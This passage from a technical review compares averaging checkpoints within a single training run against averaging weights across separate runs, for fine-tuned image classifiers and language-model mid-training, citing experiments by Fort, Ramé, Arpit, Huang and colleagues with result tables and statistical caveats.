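On GSM8K, a test of easier word problems, the averaged model scored 17 points below the base model when answering directly. Prignano and colleagues suspect that its score fell because the example problems in the prompt were in the style of a different test. They do not give GSM8K scores for the three separate runs, so the drop could come from the extra training rather than from averaging. They released the averaged model but started later training from the base model.

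Averaging runs that differ only in their seeds does not always produce a measurable gain. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tests soups of an encoder, which makes each decision in a single pass. Averages of two seeds scored 0.4 points higher than their members, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to +0.9. The average of all four seeds gained 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +1.3. With 743 items, the test may have been too small to detect gains as large as many of those for OLMo 2. Averaging still replaced several models with one, without a measurable loss of accuracy.

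All these language-model runs branched from a shared model after pre-training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averages of separately pretrained language models scored close to random guessing on benchmarks, while averages of runs that continued from one pretrained model slightly outperformed prediction ensembles.

Teams can also merge models from a hyperparameter search they would have run anyway. The developers of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the successor to OLMo 2, fine-tuned it with four learning rates in parallel, using 256 GPUs for 36 hours on each. Evaluating, merging and confirming the checkpoints then took about 12 hours.

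## Experiments that compare the two kinds of averaging

Most reported gains from model soups are measured against a single unaveraged run. To find out what separate runs add, a study has to compare the soup with an average of checkpoints from one run. Only a few studies do this, mainly for fine-tuned image classifiers and the mid-training of language models.

### How often the members disagree

Averaging cancels only the errors that the networks do not share, so it helps to know how often they disagree. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers from several random starts. They measured the angle between two networks' weights and the share of test images the two labelled differently, for checkpoints within each run and for final networks across runs.

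Checkpoints of one run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks trained from different starting weights had almost perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed much more often. Fort and colleagues also made new networks by moving a trained network's weights in random directions, and by drawing weights from a distribution fitted to the last part of its run. These networks could make predictions similar to the original's even when their weights were far from the original weights.

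The difference was larger on unfamiliar images. The team took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and showed them photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. It measured how much the networks' predicted probabilities differed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when all the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.384 between independent runs and 0.153 between checkpoints of one run.

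The training schedule may explain some of the similarity within a run, because the team halved the learning rate every ten epochs, and a falling rate makes late checkpoints more alike. But in another experiment, a ResNet-18 trained for three cycles of 50 epochs, with the learning rate raised again at the start of each cycle, and networks from different cycles still disagreed less than networks from different random starts.

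Independent runs share some errors too. If two classifiers with ten classes are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues derived this limit on disagreement for any accuracy, and their independently trained networks disagreed less often than that.

These results measure diversity, not the gain from averaging the networks' weights, which usually fails for networks from different random starts. Runs with a shared start would probably disagree less. Changing either the starting weights or the data order alone made the predictions differ, but the starting weights had the larger effect. Data order mattered more at high learning rates.

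Ramé and colleagues measured diversity among networks fine-tuned in separate runs. The networks' weights can be averaged because all the runs start from the same pretrained network. For each pair of networks, the researchers divided the number of test images that only one network got wrong by the number that both got wrong. This ratio was higher for networks from two separate runs than for two checkpoints of one run. It rose further when the runs used different hyperparameters, data or training objectives.

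They then tested whether this diversity improves accuracy. They ranked 60 networks from 60 runs by validation accuracy, did the same for 60 checkpoints of one good run, and averaged the best M from each list. The two averages started at the same accuracy and improved as M grew, but the cross-run average improved more. Both averages used the same number of members and the same selection method, but the cross-run average took more training compute because its members came from 60 runs instead of one.

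### Fine-tuned image classifiers

Ramé and colleagues ran their main experiments on DomainBed, whose five datasets each contain several kinds of image. OfficeHome, for example, has artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs. For each kind of image in a dataset, the team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the other kinds and tested it on that one. Each test used 20 runs with moderately different hyperparameters.

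Ramé and colleagues computed the single-run average with a method from *Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which takes the simple mean of every set of weights from the hundredth batch to the end of the run. They did this for all 20 runs and kept the average with the highest validation accuracy. For the cross-run average, they took the weights from the best epoch of each run and averaged all 20 sets.

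Both methods therefore used the same amount of training, but not the same number of members. The single-run average contained thousands of sets of weights, while the cross-run average contained 20. The table shows accuracy when the final layer of the network started from random values:

| Dataset | No averaging | Single-run average | Average of 20 runs | Greedy selection from 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
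| PACS | 85.5% | 87.9% | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| VLCS | 77.6% | 78.4% | 79.1% | 79.2% |
| OfficeHome | 67.4% | 70.3% | 71.0% | 70.5% |
| TerraIncognita | 48.3% | 49.9% | 48.9% | 50.5% |
| DomainNet | 44.1% | 46.4% | 46.1% | 46.7% |
| Mean | 64.6% | 66.6% | 66.8% | 67.0% |

Averaging within one run gained 2.0 points, and averaging across 20 runs instead gained only 0.2 more. The cross-run average was better on three datasets and worse on two. Ramé and colleagues attribute the two worse results to a few bad runs. Greedy selection gave better results on those two datasets, which is consistent with their explanation. Most of these differences are under a point, and each figure is a mean over only three splits of the data.

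The gap was much wider when the team trained on the other three kinds of OfficeHome image and tested on artworks. Accuracy was 62.9% without averaging, 65.0% with a single-run average and 67.3% with an average of 20 runs. The team used this test for most of its analysis, but it is not typical, because the two averages were within half a point of each other on the other three kinds of image. In the original experiments of Arpit and colleagues, the same single-run method scored 66.7% on artworks, which would leave a gap of only 0.6 points.

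Starting every run from the same trained final layer helped both methods. The team trained this layer first, with the rest of the network fixed, and then fine-tuned the whole network. The mean over the five datasets rose to 67.1% for the single-run average and 67.6% for the average of 20 runs. Averaging five runs was enough to match the single-run average.

The strongest single-run baseline was SWAD, which scored 66.9%. According to Arpit and colleagues, choosing which part of the run to average in SWAD requires checking validation performance two to six times as often as usual and tuning three extra settings. Ramé and colleagues report that their best cross-run average scored 68.0%, 1.1 points more than SWAD, but it used 60 runs, three splits of the data and a pretrained final layer. With a random final layer, as in SWAD, the average of 60 runs scored 67.1%, 0.2 points more than SWAD. The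 SWAD score also comes from its developers' experiments, so the training runs differ.

Cross-run averaging needed some care to work at all. The next table shows accuracy on artworks for 20 runs under different conditions:

| How the runs differed | Weight average | Prediction ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting final layer, moderately different hyperparameters | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Different random starts for the final layer | 65.0% | 67.5% |
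| Very different hyperparameters | 56.6% | 64.3% |

Changing only the final layer's initialization removed the whole advantage of averaging independent runs over averaging checkpoints of a single run, and both scored 65.0%. When the runs used very different hyperparameters, the average of 20 runs did worse than one unaveraged network. The prediction ensemble doesn't need the runs to be similar, and it gained from different final layers.

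Using different training objectives did help. When the 20 runs were a mixture of three objectives, their average scored 68.4% on artworks, compared with 67.3% for ordinary training alone. Checkpoints from a single run normally lack this diversity because the run keeps the same objective throughout.

### When every run makes the same mistake

On ColoredMNIST, whose digits have misleading colours, neither kind of averaging helped. Ramé and colleagues again did 20 training runs for each test and used the same selection rules. Mean accuracy over the three test sets was 51.7% without averaging, 50.3% with a single-run average and 50.8% with the average of 20 runs.

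In the hardest test set, colour points to the wrong answer 90% of the time, so a network that relied on colour alone would score 10%. An ordinary network was right on 10.3% of these digits, the single-run average on 10.0% and the cross-run average on 10.6%. All the runs had learned the same misleading rule, so the error is a shared bias.

Using labelled examples from the test set to choose among networks helped slightly. Unaveraged training reached 21.5% on the hardest set, while both averages stayed near 10%. Fishr, a method that changes the training objective to discourage such rules, reached 58.9% with the same kind of selection.

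### Averaging within runs and then across them

If averaging checkpoints and combining separate runs remove different errors, using both should work better than using either alone. Arpit and colleagues tested this on DomainBed. They did six training runs with different seeds and hyperparameters, averaged the weights within each run, and then averaged the predictions of the six networks. They call this an *ensemble of averages*, and it needs six forward passes for every input.

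The table shows mean accuracy over the five datasets for three pretrained networks. ResNet-50 had the least pretraining data and RegNetY the most.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-50 | RegNetY-16GF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 64.0% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| Single-run average | 66.5% | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| Ensemble of six unaveraged runs | 66.8% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Ensemble of six single-run averages | 68.0% | 72.7% | 76.6% |

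With the two more heavily pretrained networks, a single-run average beat an ensemble of six runs and needed a sixth of the compute at inference. With ResNet-50, the ensemble scored 0.3 points higher. An ensemble of six unaveraged networks reduces both run-level error and within-run noise, but averaging thousands of steps within a run can remove more of the within-run noise.

The two methods evidently remove many of the same errors. For RegNetY, averaging within a run gained 5.0 points and ensembling gained 4.1, but using both gained 6.0, less than the sum of 9.1. Going from one averaged run to six added 1.5 points for ResNet-50, 1.1 for ResNeXt-50 and 1.0 for RegNetY, which gives a rough estimate of what separate runs still add after checkpoint averaging.

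The two kinds of ensemble are well matched, since both use six runs and six forward passes. Comparing either with a single-run average is less fair, because the ensembles take more computation to train and run. The scores for single networks are also means over several selected models, whereas each ensemble has only one score, so Arpit and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the ensembles.

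Single-run averaging may help partly by making it easier to choose a good checkpoint. On the animal photographs of TerraIncognita, the rank correlation during training between an unaveraged network's validation accuracy and its accuracy at a new location was between 0.03 and 0.30 at the four test locations. For single-run averages, it was between 0.52 and 0.90. A team that picks a single-run average by validation accuracy is therefore less likely to pick one that does badly at a new location. A cross-run average of each run's best epoch lacks this advantage, because the team chooses the epochs before averaging.

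Arpit and colleagues also tested single-run averages on familiar kinds of image, where the theory of Ramé and colleagues suggests that averaging should help less. On PACS it did help less, with a gain of 2.4 points on familiar images and 3.1 on unfamiliar ones. On OfficeHome, however, averaging gained 6.5 points on familiar images and 4.0 on unfamiliar ones. The comparison is rough because the networks in the two tests had different training data, but it does not support a general rule.

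Fort and colleagues had already found that averaging the last few epochs of each run improved a prediction ensemble on CIFAR-10. The relative gain was smaller when the individual networks had converged closer to a good solution, as expected if averaging removes within-run noise.

### Splitting the training budget of a language model

In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang and colleagues asked whether a team with a fixed budget should train one long run or several short ones, a question that none of the image experiments addressed. Their main model, Ling-3.0-Tiny, has 7.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them for each token. After it had trained on 30 trillion tokens, they started several mid-training runs, or *branches*, from the same checkpoint. A full branch lasted 600 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 25 billion.

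The five branches had different recipes:

- The baseline branch kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up.
- The data-order branch changed only the shuffling seed.
- The small-batch branch halved the batch size and lowered the learning rate by 29%.
- The decay branch lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak.
- The momentum branch raised the optimiser's momentum from 0 to 0.9.

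The team accepted a branch only if its training loss was within 1% of the baseline's. The main comparison used the baseline, data-order and small-batch branches, and the team scored the models on 41 benchmark configurations covering knowledge, language, mathematics and code. Each branch was either a third as long as the single run, which kept total tokens equal, or full length, which gave the soups three times as much training.

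| What the team averaged | Equal total tokens | Full-length branches |
|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints of the best single run | 68.55 | – |
| End points of three branches | 68.43 | 68.67 |
| Several checkpoints from each of three branches | 68.72 | 68.96 |

With equal compute, averaging the end points of three short branched runs was slightly worse than averaging the checkpoints of one long run. Averaging four checkpoints from each of the three short runs, 12 in total, was slightly better than either and used a number of checkpoints comparable to the long-run average. These results are consistent with the theory, in which averaging three end points still leaves a third of the within-run noise.

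The advantage with equal training is only 0.17 points. Huang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated trials for these scores. The single-run averages of the three branches scored 68.55, 68.46 and 68.34, so the choice of branch alone changed the score by up to 0.21. The first two branches differed only in data order, and their scores were 0.09 apart. A difference of 0.17 could be real, but one comparison is not enough to establish that. The gain of 0.41 from three full-length branches is more convincing, though it took three times as much training.

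Selection adds to the uncertainty. The team used validation accuracy both to rank checkpoints and to choose how many to merge, then reported the best configuration of each method. It acknowledges that validation accuracy is not fully independent of the reported score. The single-run baseline also benefited from selection, since its score of 68.55 is the best of three branches, but the soups were selected from more possible combinations.

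*Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes models for searching documents, shows why it helps to measure the noise between runs first. Its developers repeated one fine-tuning recipe four times and averaged the resulting weights. Across 12 test collections, the standard deviation between the four runs averaged 0.003. The weight average matched the best run on one group of collections and beat all four on another, but the developers describe the gains as close to run-to-run noise.

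Huang and colleagues checked their result in two other settings. They gave each merged model the same supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to follow instructions, and repeated the comparison on a model with 2 billion parameters and two branches.

| Setting | Single-run averages | Two-level average, equal tokens | Two-level average, full-length branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 60.67, 61.11, 60.67 | 61.39 | 61.52 |
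| Smaller model | 49.49, 49.55 | 49.64 | 50.07 |

The two-level average scored highest each time, but with equal compute it led the best single run by only 0.28 points after fine-tuning and 0.09 on the smaller model. After fine-tuning, the gap between the best and worst single-run averages was larger than the two-level average's lead. The branches also ranked differently, and the baseline branch was no longer first. The fine-tuned models started from the same merges as the main comparison, so they don't independently replicate it.

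Averaging within a run probably accounts for most of the improvement over unaveraged checkpoints. A curve the team fitted to the scores of unaveraged checkpoints levelled off at about 67.2. The best single-run average scored 1.3 points higher, and splitting the budget across branches added another 0.17. Some of the 1.3 points may come from selection, because the average uses the best checkpoints while the curve describes typical ones.

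### How many checkpoints, and from how many branches

Choosing good checkpoints mattered at least as much as having several branches. Huang and colleagues got the score of 68.96 by averaging the four best checkpoints of each full-length branch. Averaging the four latest instead lowered the score to 68.35, below the single-run average. Averaging every checkpoint from all three branches gave 68.60. Giving more weight to either the better or the worse checkpoints made little difference, with scores between 68.80 and 68.89.

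To test whether a soup does well just because it has more checkpoints to choose from, the team gave both methods 12 candidates. One method used 12 checkpoints from a single branch, saved twice as often, and the other used six from each of two branches. The two-branch average scored higher throughout training.

This rules out the number of candidates as the explanation, but the comparison did not use equal training compute. At each point, both branches had trained for as long as the single one, so together they had used twice as many tokens. The denser checkpoints would also tend to be more correlated, because they were closer together in training. The experiment is good evidence that a second full run adds something that more checkpoints from the first do not, but it does not show that two half-length runs are better than one full run.

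The team also varied the mix of checkpoints in a 16-checkpoint average, taking between two and 14 from the baseline branch and the rest from the small-batch branch. The score was highest with eight from each. The variance formulas predict this if the branches have independent run-level errors of the same size. An equal split leaves half the variance of that error, while a split of two and 14 leaves 78%, because (2/16)² + (14/16)² = 0.78.

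Adding more full-length branches raised the best score, by less each time:

| Branches | Best score | Curve through the scores for two and five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.79 | 68.79 |
| 3 | 68.96 | 68.95 |
| 4 | 69.03 | 69.03 |
| 5 | 69.08 | 69.08 |

The last column is 69.27 − 0.97/N, where N is the number of branches. This formula has the 1/N form that the theory predicts, and it matches the scores for three and four branches to within 0.01. It would give 68.31 for one branch, just below the range of the single-run averages, and would stay below 69.27 for any number of branches. The close match may be partly luck, because the theory concerns loss rather than benchmark scores, the soups share branches with one another, and each score is the best of several configurations.

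The best soups contained about 10 to 16 checkpoints in total, whatever the number of branches. A soup of two branches therefore did best with roughly five to eight checkpoints from each branch, and a soup of five did best with two or three from each. This agrees with the prediction that less averaging is needed within each run when there are more runs. A soup of four branches with too many checkpoints scored below the best soup of two.

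Huang and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which branches would merge well. They averaged checkpoints within each branch to smooth out short-term movement, then found the main direction in which the weights were still moving. For every pair of branches, they compared the similarity of these directions with the gain from merging, measured against the mean of the two separate scores. Pairs that moved in more similar directions gained less, with a correlation of −0.80.

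The five branches make ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each branch appears in four of them. The reported p-value of 0.005 therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Also, a pair whose average improves most on the two branches' mean performance might not produce the best model, since one of the branches may be weak. The result still agrees with Wortsman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models gain more from averaging when their weights have changed in less similar directions.
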